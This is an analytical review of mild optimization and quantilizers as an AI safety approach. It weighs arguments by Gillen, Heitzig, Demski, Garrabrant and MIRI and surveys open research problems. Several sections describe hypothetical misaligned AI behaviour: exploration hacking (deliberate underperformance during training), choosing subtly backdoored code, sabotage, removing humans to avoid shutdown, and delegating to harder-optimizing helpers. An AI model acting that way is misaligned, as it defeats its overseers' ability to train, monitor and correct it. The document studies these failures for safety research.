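Whether to rely on mild optimization in very capable systems is partly a matter of expert judgement. Few people have offered an opinion, and most of them did so in posts and comments on LessWrong and related forums, where there is no peer review and some writers use pseudonyms. They are also self-selected, since someone who looked into quantilizers and lost interest would have little reason to write about it. Their opinions are not independent either. Gillen used to work at MIRI, and Abram Demski, another MIRI researcher, preferred mild optimization to its nearest rival but also co-wrote a well-known list of its faults. We would therefore learn very little from counting opinions, but we can check the reasons people give for them.

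The favourable statements are mostly older than the critical ones. Gillen made his case in January 2023 and Heitzig by 2024, while MIRI's rejections date from 2025. Both supporters have since changed direction. Gillen lists among his posts one from January 2024 whose title describes misalignment and catastrophe as the "default outcomes" of training powerful AI without fundamental advances. *Detect Goodhart and shut down*, from January 2025, suggests by its title that he still took the problem seriously but was considering a different remedy. Heitzig now proposes an AI that softly maximizes human power.

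### Taking the pressure off small errors

Supporters observe that a small error in a proxy does little harm until something searches for it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of obstacles to understanding agents that are part of the world they act on, point out that a better judge may not solve this. If a system has optimized its proposals to look good to a particular judge, that judge's approval is no longer good evidence that they are good, even if the judge is a careful human. Mild optimization reduces how hard the system searches, without changing the judge.

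Demski and Garrabrant also describe four ways a proxy can fail, which tend to appear in this order as optimization gets stronger:

- *Regressional* failure is the optimizer's curse.
- *Causal* failure happens when raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal, as when someone carries an umbrella to make it rain.
- *Extremal* failure happens when optimization reaches unusual cases where the proxy and the goal no longer go together.
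- *Adversarial* failure happens when some other agent manipulates the proxy.

Some researchers present quantilization as a response to extremal failure. It doesn't help when a proxy is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it, as carrying an umbrella is correlated with rain but doesn't bring it. But extremal and adversarial failures are the hardest to notice in advance, because weak optimization may show no sign of them, so a method that keeps a system below the level where they begin is useful.

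Demski preferred mild optimization to impact measures, which penalize side effects, for a similar reason. (His answer is undated, but Gillen was already quoting it in the comments on *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*.) An impact penalty doesn't limit how hard an agent optimizes, so if the penalty blocks one harmful strategy, the agent may find a similar one that the penalty misses. A slightly wrong penalty can even make the agent's overall objective worse than it would be with no penalty. Demski granted that a mild optimizer might negligently cause a catastrophe that a low-impact agent would have worked hard to prevent, but he thought negligence was the easier problem to solve.

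That seems right for harms that are rare in the base distribution, since a quantilizer limits those without anyone having to list them. It is less convincing for harms that people routinely cause through carelessness, because the base distribution includes that carelessness.

### Useful work without a full theory of values

Gillen wanted an assistant for alignment research. Designers would give it a narrow task, such as running an experiment or solving a mathematics problem, and examples of people doing the task well and badly, with a score for each result. They wouldn't need to anticipate every terrible outcome and supply data about it, because the agent would avoid outcomes far from its examples. Gillen thinks this is feasible because uncertainty about values can be much simpler than the values themselves. A rule like "be less certain the further a situation is from the training data" is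 easy to learn, and it may still hold where a learned model of what people want fails.

He made one of the main arguments for using mild optimization, but he didn't expect the arrangement to last. He thought the criticism of impact measures that mainly applied to his own approach was Paul Christiano's worry that things could "drift off the rails". In response, he proposed using the first softly optimizing AGI to help find a more permanent solution to alignment, then building a more powerful system on that solution.

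Heitzig argued that non-maximizing agents are necessary, whatever else designers do. His reasoning, as he set it out in 2024, ran roughly as follows:

1. Powerful agents can produce terrible outcomes if they optimize for anything that isn't almost perfectly aligned with human welfare.
2. Nobody can define welfare well enough to give an agent such an objective. Welfare theorists have tried for centuries and still disagree.
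3. It isn't clear that people can prevent AI systems from becoming powerful, or would want to.
4. So no powerful AI agent should optimize for any objective at all.

He called this necessary but not sufficient, because a powerful agent with bad aims can do great harm without optimizing anything. The conclusion depends mostly on the first premise. If that premise is only that terrible outcomes are possible, the conclusion is a precaution, and how much usefulness to give up for it remains an open question.

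Some readers doubted that an agent could avoid optimizing. They argued that if its choices are consistent, some utility function describes them, which makes the agent a maximizer. Heitzig replied that this is true but trivial. For any program that returns an output for each input, one can define a function that equals 1 for the output the program gives and 0 for every other. The program maximizes that function, but nobody used the function to choose its behaviour. The danger comes from a process that searches for the highest value of a flawed score, and describing a program with a utility function afterwards doesn't create such a search.

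Supporters can also point out that developers already use something like mild optimization. Gillen noted that fine-tuned language models act a lot like soft optimizers, and best-of-n sampling with a modest n has a quantilizer-like cap. This shows that the idea is practical, but it is weaker evidence about safety, because present systems may be mild partly because their abilities are limited. A commenter called a model's limited capacity an important implicit restraint, and Gillen replied that he wouldn't want to depend on it without understanding it better.

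### A wrong goal pursued mildly

The bluntest criticism came from a commenter on Heitzig's aspiration-based designs, who thought researchers had recognized quantilization as a dead end. The commenter argued that people and AI systems come into conflict because their goals differ, not because the AI maximizes. An agent that wants only a few trillion paperclips may still expect people to shut it down once they learn of its plan, so removing them may be the surest way to get the paperclips.

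The argument works well against a satisficer, whose rule doesn't favour a peaceful plan over a violent one if both are good enough.

This objection is much weaker against a quantilizer, because Taylor's bound holds even if the agent's goal is the exact opposite of what the designers want. A bad goal makes the agent stop being useful. The objection becomes strong again if the designers have no trustworthy base distribution, or if they lower q until the agent can do things that no human does.

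One of the developers of the aspiration-based designs agreed that conflicting goals were a severe problem but did not agree that they were the only one. The developer also wasn't defending plain quantilizers. If an agent picks at random from all plans that are good enough, unsafe ones may not be rare, so the project adds explicit safety criteria. On the paperclips, the developer said that an AI's goals should come from tasks that authorized people give it, and that it should reject a task that would interfere with other people's goals. For the most powerful systems, a human jury might have to approve each plan. This answer assumes that the AI's goals come from its tasks, which other critics deny.

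In a separate discussion of Heitzig's agenda, a critic who had called maximization a red herring ended up partly agreeing with him that an agent that wanted a billion paperclips would be much less dangerous than one whose goal had no limit, because it might decide its best chance was to improve the paperclip business. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, the 2026 proposal to give AI systems some of what they want, makes a related comparison with hunger. Evolution gave people a strong desire for food, which is hardly a moral motive, but where food is cheap, people can have that desire and still be good. Unintended goals are dangerous mainly when the best way to satisfy them is to get around human control.

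The claim that the field had recognized quantilization as a dead end overstates the record. Demski and Garrabrant called it "in some ways very appealing" and saw room for improvement.

### Turning the setting up

Demski and Garrabrant's main complaint is about the setting that controls how strongly the system optimizes. Designers who accept more risk get better apparent performance, and this can continue until a failure that may be sudden. In the stock-trading example, the setting is q, and the table shows what happens as it is lowered, with 100 decisions at each value.

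| q | Expected profit per decision | Expected true value | Chance of a crash in 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies the human trader) | 3.5 | 3.4 | 0.01% |
| 0.25 | 8.2 | 7.8 | 0.04% |
| 0.1 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 10.1 | about 0 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 11.0 | −90 | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 19.9 | −990 | 63% |

The first two reductions in q bring large, real gains. The next two do serious damage in expectation, but the designers have about a 90 percent chance of getting through both without seeing a crash. If they see none, they might well lower q again.

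A participant in another LessWrong discussion expected mild optimization to fail because it only weakens the bias toward overrated options, so the error would still grow without limit as systems became more capable. This fairly describes a quantilizer whose designers keep lowering q to improve its performance. But if q and the base distribution are fixed, a better search only helps the quantilizer find the same top fraction of options, and its bound doesn't change.

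Demski disliked giving people a slider between "safety" and "capability" and hoping they would set it well, and he admitted that mild optimization has this problem too. He would have preferred a theory that gives the best setting. Gillen claimed to have one, since his method calculates how strongly to optimize from a measured limit on the proxy's error. A reader warned that people would still want to increase optimization in small steps that each seemed harmless, and would notice the threshold only after crossing it. Gillen hoped that a calculated value would be less tempting to change than an arbitrary one.

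Competition makes this worse. *Can we just make it lazy?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that companies are unlikely to build AI that holds back, because users don't want a lazy assistant and companies don't want one that is lazy about keeping users engaged. Published training recipes partly support this argument. Several developers weakened or dropped the KL penalty, mostly to improve performance or reduce costs.

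But the same developers limit optimization when too much of it spoils the product. DeepSeek restricted training on learned helpfulness rewards to a few hundred steps, and OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. Commercial pressure seems to encourage mild optimization where customers quickly notice the damage. It offers little protection against a failure that happens once in a million uses, the kind a quantilizer is meant to limit.

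### Helpers that don't hold back

A design *tiles* if an agent of that design has reason to build successors that share it. Demski and Garrabrant doubted that quantilization tiles, because a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds another agent. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about lazy AIs, writing, "Satisficing AIs aren't a stable equilibrium." A lazy AI could hand its work to a harder-working one, and it wouldn't object to removing its own laziness if doing so took little effort.

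This doesn't mean that a satisficer must build a maximizer. Demski and Garrabrant report that the formal results on how an agent can trust its future self apply so far only to limited kinds of agents, such as satisficers. A satisficer can therefore have good grounds for building another satisficer, though it has no reason to insist on one.

*Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, a post by Alex Appel, tries to solve a deeper problem with randomizing agents. A lottery's average value never exceeds that of its best prize. So an agent that judges everything by a single utility function loses nothing, by its own standard, if it replaces its random choice with the best option, or itself with a maximizer.

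An agent has a reason to keep the quantilizing rule and pass it on if it judges each policy by the true value that policy guarantees, given a limit k on the proxy's average error. Taylor's worst-case argument uses the same standard. In the trading example with k = 0.5, the best quantilizer guarantees 6.2. The best single action, always trading on the price gap, guarantees 5.0, and always causing a crash guarantees only about −499,000. Randomizing is therefore the agent's best choice by its own standard.

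A commenter on Appel's post thought this hid most of the difficulty inside k. If the limit on average error holds, a policy that builds a harmful optimizer must already be very rare in the base distribution, so even an ordinary quantilizer is safe from it. But simple base distributions don't separate policies that build optimizers from those that don't, so policies that build them may dominate the top of the ranking. Using human behaviour as the base distribution may not solve this either. Engineers often tackle a hard problem by training a model or running a search program, and if they did so in one job out of twenty, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 could do so every time.

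The commenter suggested drawing simple, cautious boundaries around familiar situations and having the agent assume the worst beyond them. But this gives the agent an incentive to stop people from taking the world across those boundaries. Gillen's best guess in 2023 was to penalize plans that gain much more power than a quantilizer would be expected to have. That penalty is close to an impact measure, so it brings back some of the problems that led Demski to prefer mild optimization.

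### What a trained model has come to want

The argument so far depends on designers being able to get an AI to follow a chosen decision rule. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) denies that they can. It distinguishes *outer alignment*, picking the right goal for an AI, from *inner alignment*, getting any particular goal into the AI at all. Mild optimization mostly addresses the outer problem, by making an imperfect goal less dangerous. MIRI considers the inner problem more fundamental and thinks developers are very far from being able to give a superintelligent system a goal, even a bad one.

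Its main analogy is evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes. People ended up with other desires, such as a taste for sugar and fat, which served that end until people could make junk food. If training works in a similar way, limiting how hard it selects for a high score doesn't determine what goals the resulting model will pursue, or how hard.

A KL penalty can miss a change in a model's goals because training averages the divergence over only the prompts it uses. If a model has acquired a new goal but behaves exactly like the reference policy on all those prompts, its measured divergence is zero, and the penalty has no effect on what it does in situations that training didn't include.

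The objection applies to one part of Gillen's plan. He thought engineers could build a softly optimizing planner of low to medium ability by hand, but that they might have to train a more powerful one on an objective whose best solution is a soft optimizer. If MIRI is right, this could produce a planner that behaves softly only during training. Yudkowsky and Soares add that lasting laziness seems especially hard to achieve.

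Designers can respond by limiting optimization when the model is used instead of during training. If a hidden goal leads a fixed model to sabotage one answer in 10,000, best-of-16 sampling returns a sabotaged answer at most 16 times in 10,000. This protects against rare misbehaviour, but not against a model that behaves well until a particular opportunity arises and then sabotages every answer.

There are also some grounds for optimism, because a training process that optimizes a score hard need not produce an agent that does the same. Training optimized GPT-3 hard to predict text accurately, yet the model doesn't behave as if its goal were text that is easy to predict.

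Alex Turner drew a more hopeful conclusion from a similar distinction. In his comments on Gillen's post, he contrasted an agent that makes plans in order to have fun with one that looks for plans its own "how fun is this?" judgement will rate highly. The second agent would accept a plan that fools its judgement, while the first would reject that plan because it wouldn't be fun. Turner argued that only the second kind of agent needs a judgement that can't be fooled. On this view, mild optimization addresses a problem that a better design would avoid. Gillen had written that any useful agent must do something equivalent to optimizing against a judge internally. He withdrew that paragraph after Turner pointed him to a worked alternative, though he said he probably still didn't understand the distinction.

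MIRI's argument is about systems that don't exist yet, and others read the evidence differently. A Lawfare review calls the central thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book unproven. According to the review, the thesis depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in taking over, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. If imperfect AI has time to do a lot of useful work before then, mild optimization could matter even if it eventually fails.

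### Facts and standards

Some of these disagreements are about facts that research could settle. Gillen's plan depends on early systems making real progress on alignment while their limits still hold. MIRI rejects that. It calls plans to align superintelligence with the help of unaligned AI unsound, and expects the work to take perhaps several generations of researchers. Another question is whether models trained to optimize softly continue to do so in unfamiliar situations, which researchers could at least begin to study on present models.

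Some disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts, because people want different things from the method. The 2016 agenda aimed for techniques that would work on systems far more capable than any that existed. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a similar check of what would happen if the system actually maximized its objective. Mild optimization does badly on that check almost by definition, since its purpose is to keep the system from doing so.

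Suppose a mildly optimizing assistant has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in any year. The risk is about 3 percent over three years and about 63 percent over a century. Someone who needs three years of help with alignment research, and thinks the alternative is riskier, could reasonably accept the assistant, but someone looking for a permanent way to live with superintelligent systems could not. They could agree on the annual risk and still disagree about whether a stopgap is good enough, because they are planning for different lengths of time.

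Demski preferred a backup plan in this sense. He thought that while researchers were still so confused about what a preference is, it was hard to be confident that either mild optimization or an impact measure would avoid hugely violating people's preferences.

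## Which open problems are ranked highest

None of the main research lists ranks the open problems of mild optimization by importance, but the lists do show which problems recur, which no longer appear and which have been renamed.

### The lists and how they are ordered

Taylor and colleagues made mild optimization the seventh of their eight topics in 2016, but the numbers are not a ranking. They suggested four lines of work:

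- a penalty on high measured intelligence that leads a system to reach its goal quickly and without waste, instead of just making it less intelligent
- test environments modelled on classic Atari games, with bugs that a clever player could exploit, to find methods that score well without using the bugs
- an extension of quantilization to settings where a suitable base distribution is hard to specify
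- ways to remove a system's incentives to modify itself or to outsource computation to the outside world

Two of their remarks come close to setting priorities. They called the choice of base distribution the main problem with quantilizers, and they expected the fourth line of work to greatly simplify mild optimization. If a system had no incentive to acquire more resources, engineers might be able to adjust its capabilities until it could achieve only good-enough results.

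Arbital's undated and unfinished list describes five subproblems at length, with mild optimization fourth. Its writers chose problems they thought might be ready for technical work, so they selected for tractability as well as importance. A commenter there proposed first identifying the problems that machine learning can't solve, such as philosophical ones, and postponing the rest, because later researchers will have better algorithms. By that rule, researchers could postpone work on imitating people, but perhaps not the question of what counts as trying too hard.

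The 2017 analysis of corrupted rewards ends with seven questions in no stated order of priority. Three concern quantilization: whether a quantilizing agent can run efficiently and keep its guarantee, whether it can adjust its own threshold as it learns, and whether quantilizing helps an agent that has some independent evidence about its rewards, but not quite enough.

The AI Safety Camp team's 2023 *AISC team report* lists one piece of further work, an empirical comparison of soft optimizers with an imperfect Bayesian maximizer. The team was also still confused about what a correct prior would have to contain, though its best guess included flat rules such as "don't kill people".

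The Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), has the largest recent list of open problems. The fund began in August 2025 with over £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants.

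Neither "mild optimization" nor "quantilizer" appears in AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, *Learning Theory*, *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* or *Economic Theory and Game Theory*. However, *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* suggests KL limits as a possible tool for two other problems.

One is *exploration hacking*, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can during training so that training won't change it. The other is *exploitable search*. Many tasks have many correct solutions, and a misaligned model could keep choosing the ones that also serve some harmful purpose. Suppose 1,000 programs pass every check and one of them hides a security hole. A model that is free to choose could submit that one every time, while a model that has to choose at random would submit it one time in a thousand on average. Over 100 such tasks,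 the chance that random choice produces at least one program with a hole is still about 10 percent.

A quantilizer would randomize in this way if its base distribution gave all 1,000 programs the same probability. The ideal KL-penalized policy would too, because equal rewards leave the base proportions unchanged. But with a coefficient of 0.001, the penalty for always submitting the flawed program would be only 0.007 points of reward, so a weak penalty would do little to correct this behavior. AISI asks researchers to test whether KL penalties and several other methods work on this problem, which is close to mild optimization, though AISI uses a different name.

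The omission of mild optimization by name is weak evidence that it is a low priority. Hilton (2025), in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, wrote that the fund deliberately chose areas the field underrates. A topic with so few researchers could easily have qualified, so its absence suggests that the compilers either didn't rate it highly or didn't think of it. However, AISI's *Our priority research areas* warns against judging a topic's importance by how much detail it gets, which mostly reflects what AISI and its collaborators had already worked on. The list runs roughly from the most theoretical areas to the most empirical, and AISI also welcomes proposals outside it.

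AISI's alignment team thinks that researchers find it hard to identify the most critical problems, and so tend to work on those that are theoretically appealing or easy to test. The team proposes organizing research around sketches of *safety cases*, which set out the claims, arguments and evidence needed to show that a system is safe. A safety case for a quantilizer would need at least four claims: actions drawn from the base distribution do little harm on average, the designers have set q high enough, the cap holds over the whole task, and the system and anything it builds follow the rule. The first four rows of the table correspond to these claims, and the other three concern how to measure optimization and error and how to test the result.

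| Problem | Taylor and colleagues | Arbital | Corrupted-reward analysis, 2017 | *AISC team report* | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A base distribution worth trusting | Quantilizing when the base distribution is hard to specify | Imitation with a probability for each human act | – | – | – |
| Setting the limit without trial and error | – | – | A threshold that adapts as the agent learns | What a correct prior must contain | The best trade-off between usefulness and the chance of harm |
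| Guarantees over many steps | – | – | A practical agent that keeps its long-run guarantee | – | Bounds for worlds with irreversible mistakes |
| Limits that survive self-modification and delegation | Removing incentives to self-modify or outsource | A rule that rejects harder-optimizing helpers | – | – | Guarantees that outlast self-improvement |
| A definition of strength without a base distribution | A penalty based on an intelligence measure | A description of "not trying so hard" | – | – | – |
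| Detecting heavy-tailed error in reward models | – | – | – | – | Warning signs of reward hacking, but not of heavy tails |
| Evidence from agents doing long tasks | Games with exploitable bugs | Toy models and machine-learning examples | Tests of quantilizing agents | Soft optimizers against an imperfect Bayesian | Benchmarks for exploitable search; models trained to misbehave |

Only the last row has an entry from every source, but the four older sources call for experiments of any kind, not specifically experiments on long tasks.

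### A safe starting point and a justified limit

A trustworthy base distribution would often contain good solutions to the task, and designers would have evidence that it rarely does serious harm. That evidence is hard to gather, because to be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in a million actions are disastrous, designers would need to observe about three million actions without a disaster.

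Arbital's longer list includes imitation that also gives the probability that a person would take each action, which is nearly a specification for a base distribution. Language models give such probabilities for text, but these are only estimates of what people would do. The best partial result on making the estimate safe is Cohen and colleagues' pessimistic imitator, which has a proof but had no practical version when published.

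A solution to the second problem would let designers calculate the limit from quantities they can measure before deployment. Taylor's worst-case formula and Gillen's bound from learning theory both allow this if the designers know the proxy's average error.

A calculated limit can still fail if its assumptions are wrong, as a 2017 experiment shows. Agents moved around a grid of 25 tiles, one of which displayed a false maximum reward. The formula for corrupted rewards gives a threshold of 0.8 when one state in 25 is corrupt. The table lists the average true reward per step.

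| Agent | One good tile | Four good tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary maximizer (Q-learning) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.74 |

The formula assumes that good states are common, which is far from true of a grid with one good tile. On that grid, its recommended threshold did much worse than a threshold of 0.2. With four good tiles, the difference between the two thresholds was within the noise. A designer who didn't know how many good states existed could not have picked the better threshold from the formula alone, which is the reason to want a threshold that adapts.

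AISI approaches the same problem through economics. In 2015 Gabriel Carroll showed that an employer who doesn't know what a worker can do gets the best worst-case outcome by paying the worker a fixed share of the output. The result assumes that the worker can't do anything severely harmful, such as sabotage. AISI asks what arrangement would be best without that assumption, given that making harm less likely also makes an AI less useful. Taylor's hidden-harm argument answers one version of this question, but it assumes the designer has a trusted base distribution and a limit on its average hidden harm.

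### Long tasks and helpers

A guarantee over many steps would limit the harm of a whole task. Where harms don't simply add up, designers could get one by quantilizing over complete attempts at the task, but an eight-hour task with q = 0.01 would then take about 100 attempts, or 800 hours of work. All but one of those attempts would have to happen in a simulation good enough to show which ones score well.

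In AISI's version of the problem, the environment contains traps (states the agent can never leave) and may not match any of the agent's hypotheses. AISI asks for an algorithm whose total regret still grows more slowly than time, so that the average loss per step falls toward zero. It suggests password-guessing games as a test. An agent can't safely learn about a trap by falling into it, so such an algorithm would probably need an outside source of caution, perhaps a base distribution or advice from a person.

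For a limit to hold when the agent delegates, it would have to cover any helper the agent builds, and the agent would need a reason to keep the limit. Appel's argument about guaranteed true value provides such a reason and is the best partial result.

AISI asks for rules of belief and action that remain valid after an agent improves itself. It also asks whether researchers could detect when two parts of one network begin to treat each other as agents with private goals, and then design training that prevents this. AISI doesn't discuss delegation by mild optimizers in particular, but such a detection method might catch delegation inside a single model, where no separate helper would be visible.

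### Measuring strength and error

None of the proposed definitions of strength gives designers one setting that works across tasks, because each needs its own reference point.

The AI Safety Camp team pointed out that ordinary training produces one kind of softness. Networks are usually trained by *stochastic gradient descent*, which bases each adjustment on a small random sample of the data. If the size of the adjustments stays fixed, the noise from this sampling keeps the network from settling at the best solution, and larger adjustments keep it further away. A network with many parameters almost never gets close. If a million parameters each varied independently by the same typical amount, the network's distance from the best solution would stay at about 1,000 times that amount.

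The size of the adjustments therefore controls how soft the optimization is, without requiring a base distribution over actions. But this softness applies to the search for a network's weights, and the resulting network may still pursue a goal aggressively. Developers also usually shrink the adjustments as training proceeds, so the team could only conjecture that the result holds in real training.

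To detect heavy-tailed error, researchers would have to estimate how large a reward model's mistakes become on outputs they have never sampled. The best partial result comes from Kwa and colleagues, whose tests of two reward models mostly showed light tails. But if an error occurs once in a million outputs, a sample of 30,000 has only a 3 percent chance of including it.

AISI proposes testing whether a different warning sign predicts reward hacking: a sudden disagreement between two reward models trained on separate features of the same outputs. For code, one model might receive only the program's text and the other only its behaviour when run. The test could reveal an exploit that only one model rewards, but it would miss one that both reward.

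AISI also asks whether designers who can't identify the true reward could still find upper and lower bounds on it that are tight enough to rule out catastrophic actions. In the stock-trading example, even a maximizer would reject a crash if it ranked actions by their lower bounds and the crash had a lower bound of −100,000. Designers would then no longer need to know how heavy the error's tail was. But finding a correct, tight bound for unfamiliar actions may be just as hard.

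### Evidence from agents

The most useful experiment would train versions of one agent under tight and loose limits, give them tasks lasting hours, and count how many tasks they complete and how often they try to exceed their authority. Cohen and colleagues took a small step toward this by comparing two KL budgets in simulated conversations. If a tighter limit cut the share of runs with such an attempt from 2 percent to 1 percent, researchers would need about 2,300 runs of each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. For eight-hour tasks, that is over 18,000 hours of agent time per version. A large AI company could afford this, but few academic groups could.

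AISI notes that reward hacking by frontier models in coding environments is already well documented. Researchers therefore no longer have to plant bugs in games to study exploitation. AISI still wants deliberately misaligned models for controlled tests, including some that misbehave only after a set number of steps or amount of reward. Models with delayed misbehaviour could show whether a limit that looks effective early in a task still works later. AISI also asks for a simple benchmark to reveal exploitable search.

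### What changed between 2016 and 2026

The eight topics of 2016 correspond only loosely to the questions in the four AISI research areas named above.

| Topic in 2016 | Closest question in those areas |
|---|---|
| Recognizing ambiguous cases | When a model should decline to answer |
| Imitating humans reliably | No direct successor |
| Helping overseers judge an AI's work | Scalable oversight |
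| Goals about the world, not sensor readings | Rewards that depend on hidden facts |
| Conservative concepts | Upper and lower bounds on the true reward |
| Impact measures | No direct successor |
| Mild optimization | KL-regularized training as one possible tool |
| Removing incentives to deceive or seek power | Tests for deception; training agents to ignore later rewards |

Oversight has gained the most. It recurs in all four areas, and AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* lists it first.

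None of the seven problems in the earlier table is solved. Two practical obstacles from 2016 have become much smaller, because KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved and language models provide a base distribution that is easy to sample. Taylor and colleagues rejected any solution that would need too many resources in practice. Best-of-n sampling meets that standard for short answers, but quantilizing over whole tasks may not. The penalty on measured intelligence that Taylor and colleagues proposed isn't in any of the later lists.

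Developers now treat other parts of the topic as engineering. They choose the strength of a KL penalty by trying several values, and they repair a faulty training environment when they notice a model exploiting it. AISI worries that such repairs leave the exploits that are harder to notice. If an environment has 20 exploits and reviewers can recognize and fix only 15, the model can still learn the other five, and the reviewers will see no cheating. AISI asks for a theory of this process and suggests studying it with deliberately flawed benchmarks, which applies the 2016 idea of a game with planted bugs to the developers' own repairs.

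The larger change is that a model may now actively resist its own training. Taylor and colleagues foresaw that a system might hide defects in its objective, but their section on mild optimization was about systems that optimize too hard. Exploration hacking is almost the reverse, since the model holds back on purpose. To detect it, AISI suggests using best-of-n sampling from a trusted model to estimate how much a capable model should be able to find. A model that falls well short of the estimate may be hiding its ability, but a deliberately mild agent could fall short too. Developers who want both mild agents and honest ones will need tests that distinguish mildness from hidden ability.
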